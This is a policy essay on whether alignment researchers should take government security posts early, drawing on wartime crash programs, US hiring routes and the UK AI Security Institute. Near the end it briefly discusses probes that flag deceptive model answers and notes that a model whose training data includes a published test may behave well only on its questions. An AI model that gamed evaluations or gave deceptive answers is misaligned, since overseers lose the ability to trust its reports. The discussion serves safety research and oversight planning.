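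Safety researchers would be among the first affected, because many of them test unreleased models for dangerous abilities and some work directly on the safeguards. A company that adopted the plan would have to vet much of its safety team at one of the two higher levels.

California law makes it difficult for a company to check discreetly whether an applicant has ties to a foreign intelligence service, because employers there must tell applicants about some background investigations and let them request a copy of the findings. The government could avoid this problem by keeping the sensitive information and giving the company only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state rules for a narrow set of AI jobs.

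At the end of November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the government should treat the security of frontier AI companies as its own responsibility.

An employee who passed this kind of vetting would still need a clearance to read a classified report, but the vetting would complete much of the clearance work in advance. If Owen had already explained his foreign contacts and spent two years under monitoring, officials could much more easily give him an interim clearance on the day the project began. They could do the same for his whole team, who already know the model, so Joan's clearance would hardly matter for the research posts.

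Joan estimated a 70% chance that a project would favor people who already had clearances. For research posts, 35% would be easier to defend, and using it would lower her original estimate of the chance of success from 24% to about 12%.

A Canadian alignment specialist who is not a U.S. citizen can't take Joan's job, but under Just Security's plan could pass the checks at an AI company and keep testing its unreleased models. If the government then built its project around that company, the Canadian might be more closely involved in the work than most of the people with clearances.

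## Did past crash programs need their scientists inside before launch?

Past crash programs hired most of their scientists after launch, and security rules rarely kept out anyone the leaders badly wanted. But the few people who designed those programs usually had official standing beforehand. The Manhattan Project's safety staff are the closest parallel to alignment specialists. They mostly arrived in time, but they had no authority over the experiments that killed two physicists.

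### Los Alamos

The US government had a uranium committee from October 1939, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations*. The Army took over the work in 1942, and Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, opened in the spring of 1943.

A small group of scientists was already inside the project by then. J. Robert Oppenheimer, a physicist at the University of California, had directed research on the bomb's design since June 1942, and nine universities and institutes were doing experiments for it under contract. These groups became the core of the laboratory's new staff, according to its official history, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961).

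Oppenheimer spent the first three months of 1943 touring the country to find the rest of his scientists, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Hans Bethe and Robert Bacher left radar research at MIT to join him. Richard Feynman came from Princeton with a whole research team, which had first taken apart a particle accelerator at Harvard and shipped it to New Mexico.

The planners expected about 100 scientists at Los Alamos. Instead the working population doubled about every nine months, or three times between the opening and the first bomb test in July 1945, so at least seven in eight of the people there at the end must have arrived after the opening. Many were machinists, clerks and technicians, but Hawkins and colleagues found that the number of scientists kept rising until almost the end of the war. Even so, Los Alamos never had more than a couple of thousand of the project's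 roughly 125,000 workers, according to the nuclear history blog Restricted Data (2013).

Latecomers could still get important jobs. Hartley Rowe, chief engineer of the United Fruit Company, arrived in November 1944, eight months before the test, and took charge of turning experimental models into something factories could produce.

Vetting slowed recruitment but did not stop it. Formal clearance was cumbersome, especially in the first months, so in September 1943 the laboratory got approval to supplement it by having staff vouch for one another's loyalty. Junior scientists were harder to find because secrecy ruled out recruiting trips to universities. A dean from Brown University helped find them, and the Army assigned drafted graduates to work at the laboratory as soldiers.

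Lacking U.S. citizenship did not always keep scientists out either. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, more than half of the 17 Nobel laureates who worked there during the war were foreign-born. Enrico Fermi took part in its first planning conferences in April 1943 while still a citizen of Italy, which was then at war with the United States. A British mission later added 19 specialists, who worked in nearly every division.

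One member of that mission, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. The project got foreign talent quickly but suffered a serious security breach, and a government worried about Chinese spies might not accept that risk.

### The order to clear Oppenheimer

Army security officers objected to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, because of his past associations, which included friends and relatives in the Communist Party. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, recalled in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that they had reported they "could not and would not clear him". Groves read the original evidence and decided Oppenheimer was worth the risk, according to his memoirs, quoted in Isegoria's *He had had almost no administrative experience of any kind*.

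On July 20, 1943, Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be given a security clearance "without delay, irrespective of the information which you have concerning Mr. Oppenheimer". By then Oppenheimer had been leading the design work for 13 months.

Clearance by special order was easy to lose. When Groves handed the project to its civilian successor, he told the new agency's chairman that the FBI knew of every employee with derogatory information on file. Restricted Data guesses that these included Leo Szilard, one of the first physicists to urge the government to study the bomb. Oppenheimer lost his clearance after a security hearing in 1954. Groves defended him there but said that he probably couldn't clear him under the newer rules, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

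This is a modest argument for early placement. If a general clears a safety researcher in an emergency without the usual investigation, the researcher depends on that general and may hesitate to oppose him. Joan, with a clearance from an ordinary investigation, would be somewhat harder to remove, though the clearance wouldn't help her much if officials stopped inviting her to meetings.

### Radar, codes and vaccines

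The MIT Radiation Laboratory, which developed microwave radar, went from an idea to a funded institution in weeks. In September 1940 a British mission brought the Americans the cavity magnetron, which produced powerful microwaves, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. MIT agreed to host the laboratory on October 17. Eight days later the National Defense Research Committee, a new federal body that funded military research, approved $455,000 for it, according to Wikipedia's *MIT Radiation Laboratory*.

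The Radiation Laboratory grew from 30 physicists in 1940 to almost 3,900 people by late 1945 and designed almost half of the radar used in the war, according to the American Institute of Physics. Most of the early recruits were nuclear physicists, who knew high-frequency equipment from building accelerators. Leaders recruited them mainly through personal contacts. Louis Moose, for instance, was a teaching assistant at Berkeley when his professor recruited him in May 1941, according to ETHW's *Oral-History:Louis F. Moose*. Lee DuBridge, the director, called the laboratory a "quasi-governmental agency" in *History and Activities of the Radiation Laboratory*. Its staff could do secret military work without first making a career in a military agency.

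Britain's codebreakers prepared earlier and more cheaply. In the late 1930s the Government Code and Cypher School, which moved to Bletchley Park when war came, was short of money and staff. It handled 13,990 cables in the last three months of 1936, up from 10,638 two years before, and soon needed overtime to keep up. Spartacus Educational's *Alastair Denniston* quotes a colleague, Josh Cooper, recalling that Denniston, the school's head, dined at several Oxford and Cambridge colleges and came home with promises from a number of academics.

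In September 1939 Denniston began calling up "men of the Professor type", a phrase of his quoted in Jot101's *Wartime codebreaking*. Alan Turing, who had already taken a short course with the agency, reported for work the day after Britain declared war. Denniston wanted humanities scholars as well as mathematicians, as the long list in the British Academy's *Humanities scholars who worked in military intelligence in the Second World War* (2015) shows.

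Denniston's list is the best historical argument against taking a post early. The academics kept their university jobs, went on publishing, and were still among the first to arrive. But the list worked because someone inside the agency knew what it would need and had the standing to ask for promises. One well-placed official who kept a similar list of alignment researchers might do more for a future project than several researchers in junior posts.

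Operation Warp Speed, the program to develop COVID-19 vaccines, is the only one of these cases in which companies had most of the expertise. In May 2020 Trump chose Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, and Gustave Perna, a four-star general, to lead it (Jacobs and Armstrong, *Trump names 2 new heads of ‘Operation Warp Speed’*, 2020). Slaoui stayed for about eight months, and after stepping down he reviewed the program in BioCentury's *Slaoui on Warp Speed’s successes, limitations and lessons* (2021).

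The main obstacle to hiring Slaoui was his financial interests. He sat on the board of Moderna, which had received roughly half a billion dollars in federal money for its vaccine, according to KFF Health News' *How Pharma Money Colors Operation Warp Speed’s Quest to Defeat COVID*. The government hired him as a contractor through the company Advanced Decision Vectors, so the ethics rules for federal employees did not apply to him. A letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2020) called this an abuse of loopholes that damaged trust in the vaccines. An AGI project would face the same problem with engineers who own millions of dollars in company shares, and officials in a hurry would probably use a similar workaround.

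Career staff also mattered. Warp Speed involved hundreds of officials from several agencies, according to Rappler, and two of them, Robert Kadlec and Peter Marks, had helped devise it. An AGI project could easily divide the work the same way, with technical leaders from companies and managers and overseers from government.

| Program | Inside before launch | Recruited afterwards | Checks on recruits | Who set the rules |
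|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1943 | Oppenheimer's group and university contractors | At least seven in eight of the final staff | Slow clearance, then vouching | Groves, Conant and Bush |
| Radiation Laboratory, 1940 | A small committee on microwaves | Nearly everyone | Military secrecy, with recruitment through acquaintances | National Defense Research Committee |
| Bletchley Park, 1939 | A small codebreaking agency with a list of academics | Most of the academics | Personal recommendation | Denniston and his superiors |
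| Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | Health and defense officials | Its chief scientific adviser | Ethics rules, partly avoided | Health and defense departments |

### The people who set the rules

Vannevar Bush and James Conant did more than any other scientists to shape the American wartime programs, and both held official positions two years before the Manhattan Project began. In 1940 President Roosevelt made Bush, an engineer and co-founder of Raytheon, chairman of the National Defense Research Committee. Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, succeeded him a year later, when Bush moved up to run a larger research office. The *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (1943), which confirmed Oppenheimer's duties, is on that office's letterhead.

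This supports early placement for a very small number of people. But Bush and Conant were already prominent when they took seats on committees, and they kept their jobs at the research institutions they led. They did not rise through defense agencies. A researcher following their example would do better to become a leading figure in the field than to accept a junior post at a defense agency. Groves did come from inside, as a career Army engineer, but he wasn't a scientist.

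The scientists who came later could still change the rules, because the project needed them and they could refuse to join. Groves and Conant planned to make Los Alamos a military laboratory once bomb assembly began, and to offer its scientists commissions as officers. Bacher promised to resign as soon as that happened. The Army eventually dropped the plan. Hawkins and colleagues attribute this to the civilian arrangement working better than expected.

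The recruits also opposed the Army's usual practice of telling each person only what their task required. They and the Army agreed that staff could talk freely inside the laboratory if they were isolated from the outside world, and scientific staff could attend a weekly meeting on the laboratory's main problems. Someone who already worked for the Army would have had less to bargain with. Joan might also have less to bargain with if she had been at her agency for three years while the project was trying to persuade Owen to come.

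An early start did not guarantee influence either. Szilard helped write the 1939 letter from Albert Einstein that led Roosevelt to create the uranium committee, and he worked on the project throughout the war. In July 1945 he organized a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender, but the petition had no effect.

### Radiation safety in Chicago and New Mexico

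The Manhattan Project had radiation safety specialists before it had a reactor. In 1942, while physicists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago were building the first one, the lab's head, Arthur Compton, set up a Health Division after staff became worried about their exposure. He gave it two equal aims, protecting the workers and protecting the public, according to the Nuclear Museum.

Compton hired people from hospitals and universities. Robert Stone, the division's head, was a radiologist from the University of California. Ernest Wollan, a physicist and former student of Compton's, first worked out how much shielding the reactor needed, according to ORAU's *Ernest Wollan's Film Badge from Manhattan Project (ca.1943)*. He then led the first group to call themselves health physicists, a name meant to hide what they did. Herbert Parker, who had worked on medical radiation in Seattle,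 also arrived in 1942, according to the National Park Service's *Health Physics*.

None of these people needed a government post beforehand. They had a supportive director and a clear task, and they arrived before the reactor first ran in December 1942. The equivalent for an AGI project would be recruiting alignment specialists after the project starts but before its first large training run.

The Army was slower. Groves appointed Stafford Warren as the project's medical chief in November 1943, when the huge plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford were already under construction. Warren's first task was to staff their hospitals. His relations with Stone's division were strained, as often happens when a project adds a second safety office to an existing one.

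In early 1943, Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, asked Louis Hempelmann, a St. Louis doctor he had met in California, to lead its Health Group. Hempelmann was there from the start and reported to him, but was poorly prepared. "I didn’t even know that there was such a thing as occupational medicine," he later said, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Manhattan Project Doctor Was Pioneer In Radiobiology Field*. At first he had one technician and a few assistants, including Oppenheimer's wife, to count blood cells.

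Hempelmann's work became much harder when plutonium arrived in early 1944. Plutonium that enters the body settles in bone, where its radiation can cause cancer. He and colleagues from other sites visited a Boston company that made luminous radium paint to see how another industry handled a similar danger. By March the chemists had new rules for handling plutonium, and anyone who willfully ignored them faced immediate dismissal. Hempelmann therefore had real authority before the largest shipments came.

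Hempelmann had less control over research. The planners had assumed that other sites would study how plutonium affected the body, but Hempelmann's group thought those sites were moving too slowly. In August 1944 a small explosion threw plutonium into a chemist's face, and he swallowed some. Hempelmann wrote to Oppenheimer about the danger that month, according to footnotes in the Department of Energy's *ACHRE Report*, and Oppenheimer let Los Alamos begin its own research.

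The resulting urine test for plutonium was ready in January 1945, but it became routine only after a human experiment in April. Project doctors injected plutonium into a hospital patient at Oak Ridge, apparently without his consent, to learn how much the body excretes. People whose job was to protect others from plutonium thus helped bring about one of the project's worst abuses. Safety staff in a secret program may therefore not keep to their purpose.

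From January 1943 to June 1945, the Manhattan Project had 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries, a rate about 62% below that of private industry, according to the Nuclear Museum. But those figures end two months before the first fatal radiation accident. Safety staff also did not stop the plants from releasing waste into the Columbia and Clinch rivers, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Health Physics & Nuclear Medicine During the Manhattan Project*.

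### Criticality at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

Criticality is the point at which a nuclear chain reaction keeps itself going. When an atom of uranium-235 or plutonium splits, it releases two or three neutrons, which can split other atoms. In a small piece of metal, most neutrons escape before they split another atom. Adding more metal, or surrounding it with a material that reflects neutrons back, can make the reaction grow suddenly. The burst of radiation can kill people nearby even without an explosion.

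The workers who stored enriched uranium at Oak Ridge didn't know this, because secrecy rules kept them from learning what the material was for. Water made the danger worse because it slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 more easily. A solution can therefore become critical with much less uranium than dry metal can.

Emilio Segrè, a physicist from Los Alamos, noticed the problem on a visit. Los Alamos then sent Feynman, who was in his mid-twenties, to help engineers store the material safely, as the Nuclear Museum confirms. The other details come from Feynman's memoirs, quoted in Going Postal's *Richard Phillips Feynman*, and may be embellished. He found large stocks of uranium on both sides of the same wall, although Segrè had noticed only one of them. When officers told him not to explain the danger to the staff, he gave the answer his superiors had prepared, that Los Alamos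 couldn't be responsible for the plant's safety unless the staff knew, and the officers gave way.

If Feynman's account is roughly right, a visitor took only days to fix a danger that the plant's own staff couldn't see. He succeeded because he understood the physics and because the Army needed his laboratory's approval. An alignment researcher from an AI company or an outside testing group could have similar influence over a government AGI project if officials let them in and could not easily proceed without their approval.

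Los Alamos was less careful with its own staff. In April 1944 the safety committee that Hempelmann chaired decided it could no longer cope with the laboratory's growth and asked Oppenheimer to replace it. The new chairman, Dana Mitchell, also ran procurement. The laboratory hired its first full-time safety engineer, Stanley Kershaw of the National Safety Council, at the end of February 1945, less than five months before the bomb test. Kershaw's group and Hempelmann's relied on cooperation and, Hawkins and colleagues note, were not "policing" agencies. The leaders of each technical group were responsible for the safety of their own work.

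The most dangerous part of that work was measuring how close a piece of uranium or plutonium was to criticality. Physicists moved reflecting material toward it by hand and watched how fast the neutron count rose. The Health Group's only responsibility for these experiments was to make sure the men knew the dangers. Hawkins and colleagues thought the experiments bred overconfidence because they seemed so safe when they went well.

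There had been warnings in earlier experiments. In the Dragon experiments, physicists briefly created a chain reaction by dropping a slug of uranium through a gap in a larger assembly. One burst was larger than they expected and gave staff doses of about 25 rad, though without lasting effects, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin took part in these experiments. An accident in another wartime experiment exposed four people to a large amount of radiation.

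On August 21, 1945, Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium core when the assembly became critical. He died 25 days later. On May 21, 1946, Slotin was lowering a beryllium shell over a core of the same size when it slipped and closed. He knocked the pieces apart with his hands, which probably saved the others in the room, and died nine days later. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* (1971) attributes both accidents to stacking the reflector by hand.

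The laboratory stopped doing such experiments by hand and began running them by remote control only after Slotin's death. Daghlian's accident came six days after Japan announced its surrender, and Slotin's came nine months after Daghlian's, so the usual excuse of wartime urgency does not explain them. Ignorance does not explain them either, since Slotin was one of the most experienced people in the field and had advised Oak Ridge on its own criticality experiments.

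Hempelmann had most of what early placement is supposed to provide. He joined before the laboratory opened, the director knew and trusted him, and he ran his own group. But he lacked the technical knowledge to judge a criticality experiment and the power to stop one, and the physicists who had the knowledge were the ones taking the risk. Harris and Harris propose an AGI project in which the person responsible for control must separately approve major decisions, which would fill that gap. Joan should therefore care more about whether a post gives her a veto than about whether she gets it in 2026 or 2029.

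### How far the comparison goes

The wartime cases probably make late recruitment look easier than it would be for an AGI project. In a total war, scientists accepted isolation and censored mail, and the government could draft young ones. Los Alamos tried to match many of its scientists' previous salaries, which it could afford because most came from universities. Matching the pay of leading AI researchers would be far more expensive.

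Physics was also a small field. People already at Los Alamos usually knew the senior scientists it wanted well, so vouching made sense. Vouching might still work for alignment, where many researchers know one another, but officials would be slower to trust a friend's word after Fuchs.

Universities lent their scientists to the government and expected them back. AI companies compete with one another, so they would have more reason to resist lending theirs. If they cooperated, the project would probably absorb whole teams, much as Los Alamos took in university groups with their equipment. That would again favor Owen over Joan. Warp Speed suggests the same conclusion, although Slaoui didn't have to bring a laboratory with him.

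The comparison understates the case for early placement in one way. Physicists discovered nuclear fission only in the winter of 1938-39, so nobody could have placed a criticality specialist in the War Department beforehand. Alignment researchers already exist, and some could spend the next few years learning how a security agency makes decisions. Hempelmann might have done better with that kind of preparation, though he could have got some of it at a chemical company.

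These programs are also famous because they succeeded. A program that failed because it found its experts too late would be easier to overlook, so we can't conclude from four successes that late hiring is usually safe. Los Alamos was able to learn from its accidents because each killed one person and left the laboratory intact. An AGI project might not get the chance to give its safety staff more authority after an accident.

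## Can governments bring in AI experts quickly without permanent posts?

Governments can bring in outside AI experts within weeks if they prepare. The United States has mostly not prepared, and its laws make it much easier for temporary experts to give advice than to make decisions. There would be much less reason to place alignment researchers early if they could arrive with security clearances within days of a project's launch. The US government has tried several ways of borrowing technical staff since 2021, but none has yet been shown to supply cleared experts that quickly.

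### The proposals of 2021

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a body set up by Congress and chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposed two new sources of technical staff. Members of a National Reserve Digital Corps, modeled on the military reserves, would keep their ordinary jobs and work for the government at least 38 days a year. Students at a US Digital Service Academy, a civilian counterpart to West Point, would pay no tuition and then owe the government five years of work.

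Members of Congress introduced a bill for a similar reserve in 2021 and again in 2023, but it did not become law. Congress did create an academy in December 2022, the Defense Department's Cyber and Digital Service Academy, but it is a scholarship program. Its students attend existing universities and repay the money by working for the department.

The academy would have been too slow for anyone who expects AGI by 2029, but the reserve could have been ready in time. In November 2025, the Institute for Law & AI was still recommending that the government create such a reserve.

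### The talent surge and Tech Force

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for an "AI talent surge", which relied on hiring powers that agencies already had. The government's personnel office supported it with guidance on classifying AI jobs and assessing applicants, and with a working group of recruiters and personnel staff (OPM, 2024). By July 2024 the White House counted more than 200 hires. About 50 people joined the Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps. The surge mostly aimed to help agencies use AI, so it is weak evidence of how easily the government could recruit alignment researchers.

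Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The mass dismissals of February 2025 fell hardest on probationary employees, who included many people from the surge. The Institute for Law & AI reports that a number of AI Corps staff resigned or accepted the administration's offer to leave. There seems to be no reliable count of how many of the 200 stayed, which isn't very surprising, since auditors found in 2023 that the Defense Department had trouble identifying its own AI workforce.

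The dismissals are a problem for early placement as well as for surges. Someone who took a permanent post in 2024, hoping to be in government when a project began, could have been dismissed within months. An engineer on loan from a company would at least have had a job to go back to.

President Obama created the US Digital Service to bring technical experts into government for limited terms. President Trump made it the home of DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting effort, and many of its earlier staff quit or lost their jobs. About 50 people were left by the end of 2025, according to Nextgov's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025).

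US Tech Force is the administration's own program for hiring technologists on two-year terms. Scott Kupor, the head of the Office of Personnel Management, launched it in December 2025 with a target of about 1,000 people in the first group, most of them early in their careers. Company employees can take part and then return to their old jobs, a feature Nextgov describes as unusual. Eleven months later, the program had brought in about 500 engineers, according to *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026).

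Graham (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent* that the Pentagon has had its own branch, War Force, since June. It is meant to recruit hundreds of engineers who know AI, machine learning, automation and data systems, according to Jamison (2026) in *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*.

Tech Force's result of five hundred engineers in eleven months is respectable for the federal government, but it isn't a surge. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) thinks the hiring process is part of the problem. In truly pooled hiring, agencies interview candidates on the same days and make offers on the same short timetable, so one application reaches many employers at once. FAS's *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* credits Tech Force with better marketing than earlier efforts and with new company partnerships, but not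 with truly pooled hiring.

### Executives in uniform

The Army used a much faster method for far fewer people. In June 2025 it made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta, OpenAI's chief product officer at the time, and Bob McGrew, who had run OpenAI's research. The Army commissioned them directly as officers, as it has long done with doctors and lawyers.

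The four agreed to serve about 120 hours a year, or three working weeks. They took a short course instead of the usual officer training, and the Army said they would stay out of matters involving their employers. There is little public evidence of what they have achieved.

In three weeks a year, an expert might have time to tell a general which safety tests to ask for, but not to run those tests, argue about the results and check whether anyone had acted on them. The unit does show that the Army can bring in an AI researcher it wants without making them start at the lowest rank, but the researcher has to be prominent already, as Bush and Conant were in 1940.

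### Temporary appointments

Agencies have several other ways to borrow an expert, and most of them are older than modern AI. The Institute for Law & AI compared the most promising:

| Route | Who can come | How long | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers | Two years, plus up to two more | Companies can't take part |
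| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone, including company staff | No limit if they work only when needed | They can't do the work of regular employees |
| Schedule A appointment for a critical hiring need | Anyone, including company staff | 30 days, plus 30 more if essential | The government must pay them |
| Contract | Staff of almost any organization | As the contract provides | They can't make the government's decisions |

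The staff loans suit AI safety nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, but Anthropic and Google don't qualify. The lender can keep paying the researcher's salary, so the government may get an expert for nothing. But the lender can also end the loan at any time, and a university or nonprofit might recall its best people in a crisis because it would need them too.

Section 3109 of title 5 of the US Code lets nearly every agency appoint experts. Owen could join this way and stay on his AI company's payroll by waiving his government pay. Agencies have made little use of these unpaid appointments. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, had nine in fiscal year 2021.

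The fastest route is probably Schedule A, a set of rules that lets agencies skip the usual competition for a job. The Institute for Law & AI thinks an agency might be able to appoint someone for a critical need in days or a couple of weeks, not counting the security clearance. The Office of Personnel Management can also add new categories to Schedule A without asking Congress, so a president could quickly create a special route for alignment researchers.

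**Conflicts of interest** are a harder problem than speed. An agency can reduce them by making someone a special government employee, a status for people who expect to serve no more than 130 days in a year. Special employees face lighter ethics rules and can keep drawing a company salary. But it is still a crime for them to take part in a matter that would directly affect their own finances or their employer's, unless they get a waiver. If Owen held shares in his company, he might need a waiver before advising on whether its model was safe enough for the project to use.

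The rules can also restrict experts' work after they leave government. MIT's lawyers have taken the cautious view that a professor who works on a matter as a special government employee can't work on the same matter after returning to the university. An alignment researcher might reasonably refuse to serve on those terms.

The other limit is **authority**, which matters more to the case for early placement. Outside experts can lead a project but can't supervise federal employees. Those on expert appointments also can't make final policy decisions or sit in the agency's chain of command. Contractors can recommend decisions but not make them. Agencies that rely on contractors for important work must have enough expert staff of their own to judge that work and come up with alternatives.

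An agency that planned to borrow 20 alignment researchers would therefore still want at least one or two permanent ones. They would decide whom to call, since hiring managers often can't tell a good AI specialist from a bad one, and act on the advice afterward. This need makes Joan's job at the defense agency look better, but only if she becomes the person who decides whom to call, and the agency would need very few people in that role.

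### The AI National Security Strategic Reserve

Memorandum 11 revived the idea of a reserve in June 2026. In section 5(b), the White House gave OPM's director 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" a reserve of AI talent from outside government to help with national security problems as needed. The homeland security secretary was to coordinate, and OPM had to consult the intelligence, defense and energy chiefs, among others. OPM could meet the October 3 deadline by starting work, without recruiting anyone.

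The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* promised "top non-governmental experts" but did not explain how they would join or what they would do. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) called the concept "novel and untested" and predicted problems with clearances, company pay and the ownership of ideas.

Most of what is known about the design comes from a draft recruitment website that OPM briefly published on December 1. The Washington Sun obtained screenshots, and Dagens' *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (2026) retold the Sun's story. Members would keep their day jobs and advise the Defense Department during emergencies. They would explain to officials when advanced models can be trusted, when they go wrong, and what that means for the critical systems that use them. This work is close to an alignment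 specialist's expertise. An OPM spokesperson said staff had published the page in error but that it reflected Trump's order.

By early December 2026, the reserve was a plan with a draft website. OPM had not formally opened recruitment and was still working out the conflict-of-interest rules with federal ethics officials.

According to Dagens, members must be US citizens with security clearances. An important open question is whether they would need a clearance before applying or whether the government would sponsor one.

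If applicants must already hold security clearances, the reserve will draw mainly on defense contractors, research centers that work for the government, and former officials. Early placement would then also help experts qualify for the reserve. Joan could spend two years at her agency, move to an AI company, and stay on call for as long as her eligibility lasted.

If the government sponsored clearances, Owen could complete the months of vetting while working at his company and be ready the day a project began, which would remove most of Joan's head start. The Institute for Law & AI recommended such a reserve, with members cleared beforehand, regular joint exercises, and pay and job protection like those of military reservists. The exercises would help build trust, which a clearance alone does not provide, because officials would already have worked with the people they called in.

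Under the draft, members would be special government employees, as many DOGE staff were, and would never advise on matters tied to their own employers. This rule makes sense for ordinary emergencies but fits an AGI project badly. If the government built its project around one company's model, the rule would bar the alignment researchers who knew that model best from advising on it. If the government merged several companies, the rule could exclude almost everyone useful. The government would have to grant waivers or hire these people outright.

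Others doubt the approach. Dan Meyer, a lawyer who commented on the ethics rules for such roles, told The Washington Sun that the approach "has been tried, and it has been difficult". Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists said the government needed more than a "band aid" of outside advisers. The administration had pushed thousands of full-time technology workers out of federal jobs, including more than a thousand from its main cybersecurity agency, so the reserve's members might have few expert colleagues to advise.

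### Do Anthropic engineers work inside the NSA?

If company engineers already work inside a security agency, the government has less need for a reserve or for people like Joan. Small Wars Journal states that cleared Anthropic specialists are embedded at the NSA, where they help evaluate and harden commercial frontier models, and suggests that Memorandum 11 will extend the arrangement to other agencies. It gives no source and no number of engineers, so the claim should count as unconfirmed.

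It could be true, because in May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, and someone who understands those systems has to install and repair them. But the NSA is part of that department, which had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. The NSA could be an exception, since it would have good reason to want help with a model as skilled at hacking as Mythos.

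If the report is right, a company job can lead to classified work on frontier models well before any government project begins. But engineers whose job is to make a product work for a customer may have little say over whether the customer should use it.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

Britain offers the best evidence that a government can recruit leading safety researchers late. In April 2023 it announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI, and in June it chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair it. At the time, the responsible department employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. It had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024 and over 100 in 2025, when ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. The American counterpart, CAISI, had just over 20 staff in late 2025, according to the Institute for Law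 & AI.

Several of the British recruits were people a government project would want, and they did not need years in the civil service first. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became research director. Jade Leung came from OpenAI to be chief technology officer and later also became the prime minister's AI adviser.

Pay helped the institute recruit. It added a technical allowance to ordinary civil service pay and advertised salaries of up to about £145,000 for its most senior researchers. Leading AI companies pay several times as much, so people presumably came because the institute worked on safety, had the prime minister's support, and offered access to models that universities could not get.

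That access depends on the companies' cooperation. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, but the agreement was voluntary and access was uneven at first. By the end of 2024, the institute and its American counterpart had tested new versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release.

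The institute is strong evidence against the claim that safety experts must join years ahead, but weaker evidence about a secret project. Most of its posts required only basic vetting, though it preferred people who could pass a counterterrorism check, and it could hire foreigners. It also tests models that others have built and has no power to stop a release. Its researchers joined as full-time staff, so it shows that late hiring can work but doesn't show that a government can keep experts on call.

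The institute also needed almost a year to grow from one researcher to about 30, even with money and political support. A government that waited for an emergency to start recruiting might not have that long.

### Publishing instead of joining

A researcher can also help a classified project without joining it, by publishing alignment methods that its staff can use. This requires no clearance, and the researcher doesn't have to guess which agency will host the project.

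*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that states should publish the code, training procedures and tests they use for alignment, because these reduce the risk of losing control of AI without helping a rival build more capable models. If the United States found a better way to detect deceptive answers and China copied it, both countries would be safer.

The essay concedes that alignment and capability work are hard to separate. Training a model on human feedback, for instance, makes it both better behaved and more useful. For such methods, it suggests removing the details that would most help a rival, and accepting a small drawback when that is impossible. It raises fewer concerns about interpretability tools (which examine the inside of a model), monitoring systems and the results of adversarial tests.

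This probably understates what a rival would gain. A military wants AI that reliably does what it is told, so even a pure alignment method could make a Chinese weapon more usable. Publishing a test can also spoil it, because if the questions end up in a model's training data, the model may learn to recognize them and behave well only on those questions. Researchers can avoid some of this by publishing the method and keeping the questions private.

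The essay also acknowledges that security agencies will not publish their methods voluntarily, and it proposes laws requiring them to. Outside institutions such as universities can publish methods right away without such laws, and a secret project can download them without telling anyone.

Publishing a method doesn't ensure that the project will use it well. Suppose Owen publishes a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and flags answers that look deceptive. He includes the code, the training examples and the error rates on three public models. Project staff train the probe on their own, much larger model, and it flags 4% of the answers. Those answers may be deceptive, or the probe may not work on a model that large. Owen's paper can't show which is true, because he has never seen the model. Someone at the project has to design a new experiment, then persuade a manager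 to wait for the result.

Some of what is missing is tacit knowledge. People who have used a method for years know how it usually breaks, and they rarely write all of it down. Owen could teach some of it to a visitor in an afternoon, but the project's staff might not be allowed to describe their problem to him. If the probe failed on the secret model, he would not find out and would keep improving it for the public ones.

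## How much can a mid-level specialist change inside a classified program?

A mid-level specialist in a classified program can often improve the design or testing of its next system, but can rarely make its leaders stop using the current one. The third premise of early placement is that people like Joan can change safety decisions, so the case for it depends heavily on which decisions they can change. The best evidence comes from nuclear weapons and electronic surveillance, where specialists with clearances spent years arguing for safer designs.

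### What there would be to decide

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse lists three priorities for the leaders of a government project: to keep assessing how hard alignment is, to stay willing to give up on building AGI quickly if nobody can do it safely, and to plan from the start for the world after AGI. Joan could contribute a lot to the first, for example by measuring whether methods that reduce deception still work as models grow. The second could mean giving up a race with China, which only a president could do.

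The seven safety features are more concrete. Hastings-Woodhouse does not sort them by rank, but the proposals imply roughly this division:

| Safety feature | What Joan could affect | What would be out of her hands |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of dangerous abilities | Which abilities staff must report, and the tests for them | Whether leaders act on the reports |
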